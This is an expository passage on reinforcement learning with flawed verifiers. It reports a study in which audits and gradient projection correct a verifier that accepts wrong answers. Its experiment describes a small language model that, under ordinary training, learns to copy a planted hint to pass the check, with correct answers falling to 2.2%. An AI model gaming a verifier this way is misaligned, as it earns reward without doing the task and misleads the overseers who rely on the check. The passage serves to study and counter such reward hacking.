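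They also added a learned score to a true reward in a task where the policy answered questions about a passage. One policy was rewarded only for exactly matching the reference answers. Another also earned reward when the judge classified its answer as supported by the passage. The extra reward raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test whose passages contradict common knowledge. But it lowered average accuracy on the eight original datasets from 62.1% to 57.0%, and on one of them accuracy fell below its level before training (24.2% against 33.3%). Adding the learned score is therefore better when answers supported by the passage matter enough to accept fewer matches with the reference answers.

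### Correcting a flawed verifier with audits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They proved that no method can reliably correct these errors using the verifier's output alone. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, and only one is correct. The rewards, and therefore the whole training record, are the same whichever it is. Any method that uses only this record would make the same update in both cases. If the update makes B less common, it helps when B is wrong and does damage when B is right.

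Avoiding this requires information from outside the verifier, such as knowledge of the task or an *audit*, which reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. Let $g$ be the gradient of the policy's acceptance rate and $h$ the gradient of its rate of accepted errors. Ordinary training follows $g$. Moya and colleagues subtract a multiple of $h$, after removing the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

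$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Removing that part is called *projection*. For a very small step, it doesn't change how much the acceptance rate grows. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, so any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

The table shows how fast each rate changes for a two-parameter policy with $g = (1, 0)$, $h = (0.6, 0.5)$ and $\lambda = 3$.

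| Update | Correct answers | Accepted errors | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.40 | +0.60 | +1.00 |
| Correction without projection | +0.43 | −1.23 | −0.80 |
| Correction with projection | +1.15 | −0.15 | +1.00 |

The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be large enough, here above 2.4, to overcome the verifier's push towards errors. It also assumes exact gradients, audits that cover every accepted error, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

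Without projection, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $g - h$, the gradient of the rate of correct answers, so the correction is equivalent to training on the true reward. Random audits can produce the same gradient on average. If a designer audits a quarter of accepted answers and gives each error found a reward of −3, accepted errors earn −3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0. With fewer audits, the penalty has to be larger and the updates become noisier.

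Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and errors in earlier pairs, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Supervised training had already taught it both to solve the task and to copy the hint. Each reinforcement learning run then used just 320 answers.

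| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 69.5% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 99.4% |
| With projection | All | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| With projection | A quarter | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| Without projection | All | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 99.5% |

Ordinary GRPO nearly eliminated correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run with projection, was enough to reverse this. The simpler correction without projection ended about as well, and projection mainly made learning faster. With full auditing, accuracy after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

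Audits suit tasks where a person or an expensive test can verify some answers but not all of them. They work best against errors that are already common, as in this experiment, where more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. If an exploit appears in 1% of accepted answers and the designer audits 1% of all accepted answers, only one accepted answer in 10,000 will both contain the exploit and be audited. If the exploit spreads to half of the accepted answers, that rises to one in 200.
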